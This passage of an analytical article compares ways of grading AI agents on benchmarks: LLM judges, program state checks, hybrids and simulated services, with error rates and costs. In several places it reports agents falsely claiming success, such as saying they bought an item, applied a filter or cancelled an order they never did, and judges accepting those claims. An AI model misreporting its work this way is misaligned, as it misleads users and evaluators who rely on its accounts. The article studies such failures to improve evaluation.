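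This one-bit check caught all 11 forbidden writes, but it was almost certain to, because Im counted a write as forbidden only if the task called for none, and the check tests that same condition. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the reviewers considered the write decision wrong for any reason. The benchmark's scoring marked 40 of them as failures, the one-bit check 24 and the judge 8. In most of the runs that the one-bit check missed, the agent was right to make a write but got its content or timing wrong.

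Even so, the one-bit check agreed with the reviewers on the task question in 76.6% of runs, compared with 58.4% for the judge. Im suggests that a company could supply the bit by deciding, for each type of request, whether the agent should change data. That would not be enough for many requests. For example, whether a cancellation is allowed may depend on the fare, the date or the order's status, so someone would have to set the bit case by case or write a program that applies the rule.

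### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

Im then gave the 120 labeled runs, with complete tool results, to two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table, a run is fully correct if the reviewers answered yes to all three questions. The last column applies the earlier calculation to each grader's errors.

| Grader | Agreement on the task | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | Resulting pass rate |
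|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 | 14.8% |
| One-bit check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 | 76.5% |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 | 52.6% |

Without the policy, Sol's pass rate was almost exactly the reviewers' 56.8%, but about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. It wrongly passed 13.1% of runs and wrongly failed 13.2%, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the overall rate. A judge can therefore get the success rate right while often being wrong about which runs succeeded.

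With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught every forbidden write but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures. This would lower the reported success rate for these runs from 57% to 15%.

Sol may have applied a stricter standard in some of those 40 verdicts, flagging real faults that Im's reviewers excused. Im's reviewers judged compliance by the final state, so an agent that made a mistake and corrected it still complied. Cao and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps, and found at least one fault in 27–78% of the runs that passed τ-bench.

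A judge can also be clearly too strict. For *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow company policies, two authors labeled 208 cases, each concerning one of four policies, and disagreed on only one case. They found a violation in 20% of the other 207, while an LLM judge reported one in 77%. The judge missed four violations, and 121 of those it reported, about three quarters, were false alarms. The two authors' close agreement also suggests that Im's reviewers found policy hard partly because they had to judge a whole run against a whole document.

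Im's figures apply more to the cheap judge in the main experiment than to judges in general. All the judges came from OpenAI, and the agents ran on models from April 2025. The stronger judges were tested on only 120 runs, so the gap between Sol without the policy and the one-bit check could be due to chance. But adding one document to the prompt caused the drop from 57% to 15%, which is far too large to be due to chance.

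### An audit of four benchmarks

Vaghasiya and colleagues checked the official verdicts of four benchmarks in July 2026. Two use programs as graders. The other two, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, test agents on collections of MCP tools and use LLM judges. Three experts reviewed 496 runs, spending about 11 minutes on each.

| Benchmark | Grader | Agent | Runs | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
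| τ²-bench | Program: final database and required statements | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 90% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge: claims in a reference answer | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 87% |
| BFCL | Program: calls and simulator state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 80% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge: criteria written anew each time | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 69% |

The reviewers rejected 92 of the 496 official verdicts (18.5%). The programs were wrong in 16% of their runs and the judges in 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two judge-based benchmarks was larger, and the judge with a reference answer did much better than the one using criteria a model had just written.

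The comparison between benchmarks is rough because Kimi-K2.6 produced all the τ²-bench runs and MiniMax-M2.7 produced all the others. A grading program that rejects unusual but valid solutions will look accurate if the agent seldom finds any. The difference in agents may therefore explain part of τ²-bench's lead over BFCL.

For τ²-bench, the paper also reports eight false fails and three false passes, so the official score on those 112 runs was about 4.5 points too low. Im's labels also showed more false fails than false passes for this benchmark.

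One of the eight false fails is the run described earlier, in which the agent correctly answered $708 but the grader searched for "1628". The audit lists this case under the retail tasks, although it concerns flight reservations. Either the case is mislabeled or the sample also included airline tasks.

One of the false passes is less convincing. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human employee without returning anything. The benchmark passed the run because the database was unchanged, as the gold annotation required. The reviewers failed it because the customer didn't get the returns. But the annotation implies that the task's designers didn't expect a return, and the paper doesn't say whether the shop's policy allowed one. If it didn't, the transfer may have been the right response.

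Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they have an interest in showing that existing ones are unreliable. They don't report how often the three experts agreed. The audit may overlap with the BFCL corrections that Bhat and colleagues made in *Forethought*, so the two may not be independent findings. Bhat is an author of both papers, and both describe three annotators and about 89 hours of work.

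### The same benchmark, 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Each time, the agent attempted the tasks afresh, a model wrote new criteria for each task, and the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, applied them. The spread therefore combines variation in the agent's behaviour, the criteria and the judging.

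A standard deviation of 5.4 points is large for a test of this size. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, it would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 4.7 points.

Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails would make it even smaller. The result suggests that many verdicts changed between runs, or that something affected many tasks at once, such as a temporary tool outage.

Two equally able agents, each tested once, would commonly score seven or eight points apart, so a five-point lead from single runs is weak evidence that one agent is better. The average of all 23 runs is much more precise, with a standard error of about 1.1 points.

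Scoring one saved set of trajectories repeatedly would show how much of the variation in LiveMCPBench's results came from the judge. Li and colleagues did this in the *CIPO* study with a different judge and benchmark, and their success rates varied by only about two points. This is weak evidence that the agent caused much of LiveMCPBench's variation, because the *CIPO* judge didn't have to work from new criteria each time.

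### Judges and rules for web agents

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared graders on 1,302 runs of agents using websites. The runs covered agents based on four models and tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks included shopping, posting on forums and updating records in office software. Six experts labeled the runs. A second expert reviewed one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

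The researchers tested 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rules, which check things such as the wording of an answer, the contents of a page or the final web address. They measured precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that passed.

No judge exceeded 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall when it read the agent's actions and reasoning and a text outline of the final page. The rules had 83.8% precision but 55.9% recall, so they marked 44% of the successful runs as failures. For example, one task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that correctly named Acadia in a full sentence failed because the rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

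A grader's measured success rate is the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. The rules therefore reported about two thirds of the real successes (0.559 / 0.838 ≈ 0.67), and the GPT-4o judge reported about 19% too many. The errors were not equal for all agents:

| Agent | Reviewers | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
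| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the reviewers scored GPT-4o nine points higher. The judge ranked all four agents in the same order as the reviewers, but it overrated Qwen2.5-VL by more than nine points and Llama 3.3 by less than one.

The low precision makes the judges look more lenient than they were. These agents failed almost three quarters of their tasks, so mistakenly passing even a small share of the failures lowers precision considerably. Im's main judge passed 92% of failed runs, while Lù and colleagues' figures imply that the GPT-4o judge passed about 13%.

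When the judges did pass a failed run, they had often relied on the agent's own account. In one task, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal. In another run, the agent falsely stated that it had applied a search filter, and the judge repeated the claim.

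The judges were even less reliable on side effects. For each judge, reviewers confirmed at most 14% of the runs it flagged for unnecessary actions with possible side effects. A developer using those flags would have to check many false alarms to find one real problem.

### WebJudge and a later retest

Some earlier judges of web agents saw only the last screenshot and could miss what happened before it. Others received every screenshot, which could overwhelm them in a long run. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed a judge called WebJudge to avoid both problems. It works in three steps:

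1. A model reads the task and lists the requirements for success.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, using the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final message because those messages often contained invented claims. Xue and colleagues tested it with six agents on 300 tasks on live websites. With OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human reviewers on 85.7% of runs. An earlier judge that used the same model but read the screenshots and the final message agreed with them on 78.7%. When the researchers repeated the judging three times with GPT-4o, the agents' success rates had an average standard deviation of only 1.1 points.

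On the AgentRewardBench trajectories, WebJudge reached 73.7% precision with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. The best earlier judge, which also used GPT-4o, reached 69.8%. The new procedure therefore accounts for about four points of the improvement, and the switch to o4-mini accounts for the other eight.

WebJudge with o4-mini achieved its precision partly by passing fewer runs. On one set of office tasks, reviewers judged 18.4% of the Claude agent's runs successful, but this version passed 3.5%. Across three of the benchmarks, its success rates differed from the reviewers' by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the rules and 5.9 for WebJudge with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o version is therefore better for estimating a success rate, even though it is less precise. The o4-mini version is better for collecting successful runs, for instance to train another agent.

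WebJudge did worse when another group tested it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports new human labels for two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Running on o4-mini, WebJudge passed 22% of the failed runs in one set and 40% in the other. The second set used tasks from Xue and colleagues' own benchmark, yet WebJudge agreed with the reviewers on only 64% of the runs in that set.

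Replacing o4-mini with the newer GPT-5.2 raised agreement with human reviewers from 64% to 74% on the second set but lowered it from 72% to 64% on the first. Agreement fell on the first set because GPT-5.2 rejected 57% of the successful runs, up from 33% with o4-mini, although it passed fewer of the failed ones.

Rosset and colleagues' judge also uses GPT-5.2, but it selects screenshots separately for each requirement and checks the agent's claims against them. It agreed with reviewers on 81% of the first set and 88% of the second. They developed the judge using the first set, so the second is the fairer test. Both judges use the same model, so the improvement over WebJudge must come from the procedure, including what the judge looks at.

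This study also raises doubts about the human labels. On the second set, the reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.57. After reading the new judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some reviewers may have deferred to the judge, but others had evidently missed a mistake. Rosset and colleagues also examined 30 AgentRewardBench runs that experts had labeled successful and considered eight of them failures. If they are right, the rules' recall was better than 55.9%, because some of the runs that the rules seemed to reject wrongly had failed.

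### Why the studies point different ways

Im's results look more like AgentRewardBench's when both are expressed as precision and recall, which can be calculated for Im's graders from the error rates above.

| Study | Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im | Benchmark's own scoring | 87% | 80% |
| Lù and colleagues | Benchmarks' rules | 84% | 56% |
| Im | GPT-4.1 mini judge | 58% | 97% |
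| Im | GPT-5.6 Sol judge, no policy | 77% | 77% |
| Lù and colleagues | GPT-4o judge | 70% | 83% |

In both studies, about 85% of the runs that the programs passed were real successes. The programs differed mainly in how many correct runs they rejected, which depends on the quality of the gold annotations and on how many forms a correct result can take. For example, a cancelled reservation looks the same in the database however the agent cancelled it, but a correct answer to a question can take many forms. Within AgentRewardBench, the rules' recall was 92% on a set of basic office tasks but only 38% on a harder set from the same software. Every run they passed on the basic set was a real success. A recall figure from one benchmark therefore may not apply to another.

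The type of task also affects how easily a judge can detect a failure. In customer service, an agent can break a rule and still leave a satisfied customer and a plausible conversation. Many failing web agents repeat the same steps without progress, and the GPT-4o judge detected 97% of the runs with such loops. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate desktop software, the judge's estimated agreement with reviewers was 97.0%. Of 480 runs that the judge accepted, reviewers considered 475 complete successes and five partial ones. This check was not independent of the benchmark, but the reviewers did not see the judge's scores.

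The information a judge is given also affects its verdicts, but more does not always help. Giving Im's small judge complete tool results made little difference, and giving the strongest judge the policy made it reject most correct runs. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was slightly less precise with both a screenshot and a text outline of the page than with the screenshot alone.

A reference plan can help some judges and hinder others. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to score plans of tool calls with and without a reference. The reference improved the scores of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but it reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. The researchers suggest that these two judges penalised valid plans for ordering the calls differently from the reference. That explanation is doubtful for Gemini, because a judge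 that followed the reference closely should have done much worse when given one from an unrelated task, and Gemini did no worse.

Those accuracy figures measure agreement with a program that compares each plan with the reference, so they don't directly show whether the judges recognise good plans. One person checked the program's scores on 120 plans and agreed with 92.7% of them. Many of the disagreements were over calls with extra but valid arguments, which the program penalised and the reviewer accepted. When the judges had the reference, QwQ-32B agreed most closely with the program and GPT-OSS-120B with the human reviewer.

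## Combining exact checks with a limited judge

Most designs that combine programs with a judge follow the same rule: programs decide facts, the judge decides only questions of meaning, and the judge cannot overturn a failed factual check. As a formula,

pass = g₁(s) × g₂(s) × … × gₘ(s) × J,

where s is the final state, each g is 1 if a required condition holds in s and 0 if it does not, and J is 1 if the judge accepts the run. τ-bench's reward has the same form, with a text search in place of J. If any condition fails, the product is 0 regardless of J, so the evaluator can skip the judge and save the cost of calling it.

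Adding a judge in this way can turn passes into failures but never the reverse. Suppose the state checks pass 95% of correct runs and 5% of wrong ones, and the judge passes 90% of correct runs and 40% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, together they pass 2% of wrong runs but only 85.5% of correct ones. A badly chosen question for the judge can therefore fail many correct runs. Im's strongest judge failed 40 of 55 fully correct runs when it had the company's policy, and those runs would still have failed if they had passed the state checks first.

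### Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues built the Tool-Veritas benchmark on this rule. Its tasks cover sixteen domains, including file systems, banking and calendars. After each turn, programs test conditions such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains a new event. If a tool call fails, the agent can read the error and retry, within a limit, before the turn ends. The benchmark records these repairs separately. The judge scores only what can't be checked from the state, such as the quality of the agent's messages and whether it followed the policy.

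The researchers ran six models on 70 tasks and compared the 420 verdicts with those of experts who read the full records:

| | Experts passed the run | Experts failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Veritas passed the run | 346 | 0 |
| Tool-Veritas failed the run | 19 | 55 |

The grader and the experts agreed on 401 runs (95.5%). In the other 19, the grader failed a run that the experts had passed. Most of the runs were successful, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with the experts 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still high at 0.83 (calculated from the table).

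Finding no false passes is encouraging, but there were only 55 failed runs, and 29 of them came from one weak model, Llama-3.1-8B. Even if those runs were independent, the true false-pass rate could be as high as about 5%.

The result also provides little evidence about the judge, because only two of the 348 runs that met every state condition went on to fail. At least 17 of the 19 false fails therefore came from the state checks. Testing after every turn may explain some of them, since an agent can fail for finishing a step one turn late, as in BFCL.

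The false fails were also uneven across models. Experts passed 64 runs from each of GPT-4o-mini, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.6, but the benchmark passed 58, 62 and 61, respectively. As a result, GPT-4o-mini looked the weakest of the three on the official scores.

Vaghasiya and colleagues compare the 95.5% with the agreement rates of 69% to 90% they found when auditing four other benchmarks. They warn that the tasks and models differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks. Agreement depends on the grader, how hard the tasks are, and how many correct results each task allows. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of grader to the same saved runs.

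### Narrow questions in ThinkingBox

The judge has an even smaller role in ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents on business tasks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who wants a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines. At the start, the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. At the end, the booking must contain the request, and the ticket must be marked as solved with the right resolution code.

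A program compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the correct one. The judge then decides only whether the agent told the customer that the preference is subject to availability. An agent can say this in many ways, so a text search would reject some good replies. The test ignores the order of the tool calls, so an agent may read the ticket first, and it may also skip a redundant look at the customer's profile.

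Microsoft also shows a version of the test that checks named records instead of the whole database. It would miss unwanted changes to other records, such as the cancellation of the customer's other booking.

Both versions are weak at checking the request because the database stores it as free text. The named-record test requires the exact words "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". An agent that wrote "quiet room, not near the elevator or ice machine" would fail unless the tool standardised the wording. It would be better here for a program to check that the agent added one request to the right booking, and for the judge to decide whether the text means what the customer asked for.

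ThinkingBox starts new copies of the simulated services for every attempt and shuts them down afterwards, so the final state can be attributed to a single run. The agent cannot see the calls that load the starting data and collect the results. Microsoft used this system to run 12 models on 507 tasks, 20 times each. GPT-5.4 had the best average, 65.4%. It completed 91.1% of the tasks at least once but only 25.2% on all 20 attempts.

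Microsoft assigned each failed run one main cause. On average across the models, a poor final response was the main cause of only 7.9% of failures. The rest involved tool errors, wrong changes or missing changes. So if the judge assesses only the wording of replies, the programs must detect most failures, at least on these tasks. Microsoft reports no comparison with human reviewers, so the accuracy of either the programs or the judge is unknown.

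### A judge that can only raise a score

DynamicMCPBench's optional judge works in the opposite direction. It reviews failed effect checkpoints and decides whether the agent achieved the same effect with a tool missing from the checkpoint's list. If gⱼ is the result of checkpoint j and eⱼ is the judge's answer, the checkpoint's new result is

max(gⱼ, eⱼ).

The judge can thus pass a correct run that failed the check because it took an unforeseen path, but it can also pass an incorrect run. This is an exception to the rule that a judge cannot overturn a failed check. It is defensible because the check shows only that the agent called none of the listed tools, and the program infers from this that the effect is missing.

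The instructions limit the risk by requiring the judge to answer no unless a successful tool call supports a yes. The agent's final message does not count as evidence. In run D, the claim that order 17 is cancelled would therefore get no credit.

Kamiński and colleagues tested the judge on 4,500 failed checkpoints. Four models each overturned between 4.9% and 5.7% of them. The rate varied more with the task, from 1.8% where tools had similar descriptions but different effects to 9.8% where the alternatives came from the same server.

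These rates look low, since human reviewers had passed half of the runs the grader failed. The two figures measure different things, because a failed run may contain several failed checkpoints, and the judge would have to overturn them all for the run to pass. The replay system may also lower the rates, because an agent that tries an alternative tool often gets an error and has no successful call to show the judge. Nobody checked the overturned verdicts by hand, so the share that were correctly overturned is unknown.

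### A scoring specification for the shop

The cancellation task is small enough to specify completely:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Starting data | Order 17, €40, pending; order 18, €25, pending; a new copy for every run |
| Request | Cancel order 17 and say how much the refund will be |
| Check 1 | Order 17 is cancelled at the end |
| Check 2 | Every other value in the database equals its starting value |
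| Check 3 | A tool result shows order 17's price before the agent states the refund |
| Judge's question | What refund does the agent finally tell the customer to expect for order 17? Answer with an amount, "none" or "unclear" |
| Check 4 | The judge's answer is €40 |
| Check 5, optional | No successful call changes any order except 17 |

A run passes if it passes every check in force. The program uses the judge only on runs that have passed the other checks, and it sends any "unclear" answer to a person. The judge only extracts the promised amount from the conversation, and the program compares that amount with the stored figure. The judge is not given the stored figure, so the figure cannot influence its reading.

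| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order 17 cancelled | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2. Nothing else different | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Price seen | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. Promised refund is €40 | yes | yes | yes | not asked | no |
| **Verdict without check 5** | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 5. No other order changed on the way | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
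| **Verdict with check 5** | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Run B passes because check 3 accepts the price from any tool. Run D fails before anyone reads the agent's message, and run E fails because the judge should report €65.

Whether run C should pass depends on how the shop handles cancellations. If the shop holds every cancellation until the conversation ends, the brief cancellation of order 18 affects nobody, and the shop can leave out check 5. If each cancellation immediately sends an email or releases stock, the shop should include check 5.

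Before using the specification, the shop should try it on runs that ought to fail. An agent that does nothing fails check 1, and one that cancels both orders fails check 2. If an agent cancels order 17 without looking anything up and guesses €40, it fails check 3. A message that lists both prices and promises €65 would pass a search for "40", but it should now fail check 4. Check 4 depends on the judge, so the shop should also test the judge on a range of real messages that people have labelled.

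### When nobody can build a simulator

All of these checks need a program that holds the data or a recording of real tool results. Some companies have neither the time nor a stable enough service to build one. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, PayPal researchers present *Proxy State-Based Evaluation*, a method that uses language models both to simulate the service and to grade the run.

For each task, the researchers write a scenario that contains the customer's goal and personal details, the starting data, the expected final data and the expected behaviour of the agent. An evaluation then goes through these steps:

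1. A model playing the customer sends a message.
2. The agent makes a request in ordinary words to an account tool or a shopping tool.
3. Another model plays that tool and writes a result, using the starting data and the current state.
4. A state tracker, also a model, reads everything so far and writes out what the service's data should now be. It should record a change only if the tool reported success.
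5. When the conversation ends, a judge compares the inferred final state and the agent's messages with the scenario. If the goal was not met, it decides whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault. A separate judge looks for facts that the simulated customer or tools invented.

In the published example, Sarah Cook has a balance of $100 and wants to find white running shoes she can afford, without buying them yet. If her balance is too low, the agent should add $200. The only running shoes cost $139, so the expected final balance is $300, with no purchase.

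In the scenario, the agent is also supposed to show her no shoes because the running shoes cost more than $100. That seems wrong, since her new balance would cover them. An agent that added the money and then showed her the shoes might fail for doing what she asked. So a method without a simulator still needs a correct gold annotation.

### How far "verifiable" goes

In this method, "verifiable" means that the evaluation is structured and that a reader can inspect the expected state, the inferred state and the rules that connect them. It does not mean that a program has established what happened, a distinction the paper also makes.

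The researchers report that their judges agree with people more than 90% of the time. The detailed results come from two experts who labelled 50 conversations. Both experts and the judge chose the same label 94.7% of the time for each of the two kinds of invented fact, but only 82.7% of the time for whether the agent met the goal. The lower figure is the relevant one for readers who want to know whether runs succeeded. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be the source of the 90% claim.

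Three-way agreement requires all three raters to match, so the judge may have agreed with each expert more than 82.7% of the time. But 82.7% can't be a share of 50 conversations, because any such share is a multiple of 2%. It would fit 124 agreements out of 150 if the researchers had counted each pair of raters separately, and then all three would have agreed less often than the table states.

Annotators separately checked 50 inferred states, each taken immediately after a tool call, and considered 92% correct. The tracker rereads the whole conversation each time, so an early mistake doesn't necessarily carry over into later states. Still, if final states were wrong at the same rate, the judge would be comparing the scenario with an incorrect state in about 8% of conversations.

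Changing the models that run the evaluation changes the scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and GPT-5 as the simulators, GPT-5's success rate as an agent fell from 85.8% to 75.8%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 65.6% to 53.8%. The ranking of the five agents stayed the same. The method is therefore better supported for ranking agents than for estimating how often they succeed.

When language models replace a programmed simulator, the same call in the same state may no longer return the same result. A simulated tool may also accept requests that the real service would reject, or reject requests it would accept. Because the tools accept requests in ordinary language, the evaluation doesn't test whether an agent can fill in a real function's arguments correctly.

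The tracker infers the final state from the conversation, whereas a database records what the tools changed. In run D, the agent claimed to have cancelled order 17 but never called the cancellation tool. A database would still list the order as pending. The tracker should too, but it also reads the agent's claim, and only its instructions prevent it from marking the order as cancelled.

### How errors combine

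An evaluation can go wrong in the task, the simulation or the grading. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a formula for the combined effect:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. V₂ measures how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ measures how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, the overall validity is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, so a benchmark may have less than half the validity its users assume even if each part looks acceptable.

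Caban presents the formula as a conceptual model, not a theorem, and it assumes that failures at the three stages are independent. A small count shows how much depends on that. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 30 are badly designed, the simulator misbehaves on 20 and the grader is wrong on 25:

| Where the faults occur | Tasks with no fault |
|---|---|
| Independently | about 42 |
| On the same difficult tasks as far as possible | 70 |
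| Never on the same task | 25 |

If validity means the share of tasks without a fault, the product is neither an upper nor a lower limit when the faults are related. The second row is a counterexample to Caban's claim that the product remains an upper limit even when models from one provider do all three jobs.

In practice, faults in different parts of the system are related. When the PayPal researchers used a weaker model for their state tracker, the share of conversations in which the simulated tools returned made-up facts rose from 1.3% to 3.6%, because the tools read the tracker's output. Shared faults also weaken a design that relies on one part to catch another's mistakes. If the state tracker records an agent's false claim as true, a judge from the same model family may accept it too.

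The three factors are also different kinds of quantity, because V₃ is a chance-corrected coefficient such as kappa, not a share of correct verdicts. For Tool-Veritas, agreement was 95.5% and kappa was 0.83, so using one instead of the other changes the product considerably.

Caban estimates V₁ and V₂ for five benchmark configurations but leaves V₃ blank for all of them. Four are graded by a fixed program, so there is no second rater to disagree with it. The fifth, WebArena, partly uses a judge, but nobody has published the comparison needed to estimate V₃. A program can still be compared with human reviewers, as Im did with τ²-bench, but there is no agreed way to include the result in Caban's model.

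Some of the estimates are doubtful. For τ-bench's retail tasks, Caban sets V₁ at 0.62, using the do-nothing agent's 38% success rate on the airline tasks instead of its 6% on the retail ones. The V₂ estimates are better supported because they come from Seshadri and colleagues' tests with real users. Caban converts those results to 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues also found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to nine points depending on which model played the user.

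The formula is therefore more useful as a reminder to test every stage than for calculating a number. Adding a judge to the shop's specification would not correct a simulated customer that behaves unlike real customers.

### Grading the saved output again

One way to find faults after an evaluation is to run the grader a second time on what the agent left behind. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, make this the first of four checks on a recorded pass:

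1. Does the benchmark's own grader reach the same result from the saved output?
2. Can the answer be traced to something the agent computed or read?
3. Is the agent's claim of success consistent with the new grade?
4. Do five fresh runs of the same task get similar scores?

Language models label some of the evidence by majority vote, but the decisions follow fixed rules, and the original score remains unchanged. The study tested five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42.2%) cleared all four.

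Most of the rejections did not depend on the model-assisted checks. The new grade or the repeated runs were enough to reject 50 of the 65 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench.

The remaining share does not estimate how many passes were correct. If an agent completes a task properly once and fails it the next time, the agent is unreliable, but the first verdict was still correct. A pass also fails the first check if the grader cannot run again on the saved files, as happened with 11 of the 108 tasks on Agents' Last Exam.

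Depending on the agent, the new grade changed between two and nine recorded passes to failures, and one or two recorded failures to passes. When Sediqin and colleagues ran the graders five more times on the same output, the verdicts never changed. These contradictions therefore probably came from differences in the files or the surrounding software, not from chance.

For the shop, an independent grade would mean replaying the saved calls on a new copy of the starting data and applying the checks again. This could reveal that a run began with leftover data or that the log had lost a call, but not that the specification was wrong, because an incorrect stored refund would make both grades wrong in the same way. The third check also separates a false claim by the agent from a mistake by the original grader, which comparing the claim with the recorded score alone would not do.

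### What the designs cost

The designs differ most in who does the work, and when:

| Design | Building | Each run | Upkeep | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with state checks | Program every tool and write a correct result for each task | Almost no grading cost | Update the tools and results when the service changes | Data and actions, but little of what the agent means |
| Simulator with a limited judge | The same, plus questions and labelled examples | At most a few short judge calls | Also retest the judge when its model changes | Data, actions and selected statements |
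| Recorded replay with an optional judge | Record and check a successful run | Almost nothing, or a judge call for each failed check | Record new runs when live services change | Routes close to the recorded one |
| Models as tools, state tracker and judge | Write a detailed scenario, but no tool code | Many model calls | Revise scenarios and retest every model's role | Services that are hard to simulate or do not exist yet |
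| Judge alone | Write a prompt or rubric | One call that reads a long record | Keep comparing verdicts with human labels | Any recorded task, but weak on forbidden changes |

The running costs can differ by an order of magnitude. Suppose a conversation has three customer messages and six tool calls. With a programmed simulator and a limited judge, the evaluation needs four model calls besides the agent's own, three for the customer and one for the judge. Proxy State-Based Evaluation needs 17, with three for the customer, six for the tools, six for the state tracker and two for the judges. Many of those calls are also longer, because the tracker rereads the conversation after every tool result.

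A simulator can take a long time to build. AppWorld's simulator and benchmark took 14 months, whereas the PayPal method lets a team test an agent while its tools are still under development. But for a shop with four tools and three fields per order, a simulator is a short program, and replacing it with models would save little work and lose the exact record of the orders.

Upkeep depends on where a rule is stored. If the shop introduced a €5 cancellation fee, the developers would have to change the stored refund from €40 to €35 in this task and make similar changes in others. If the simulator instead calculated each refund from the order's price and the current fee, a single change to the program would update every task.
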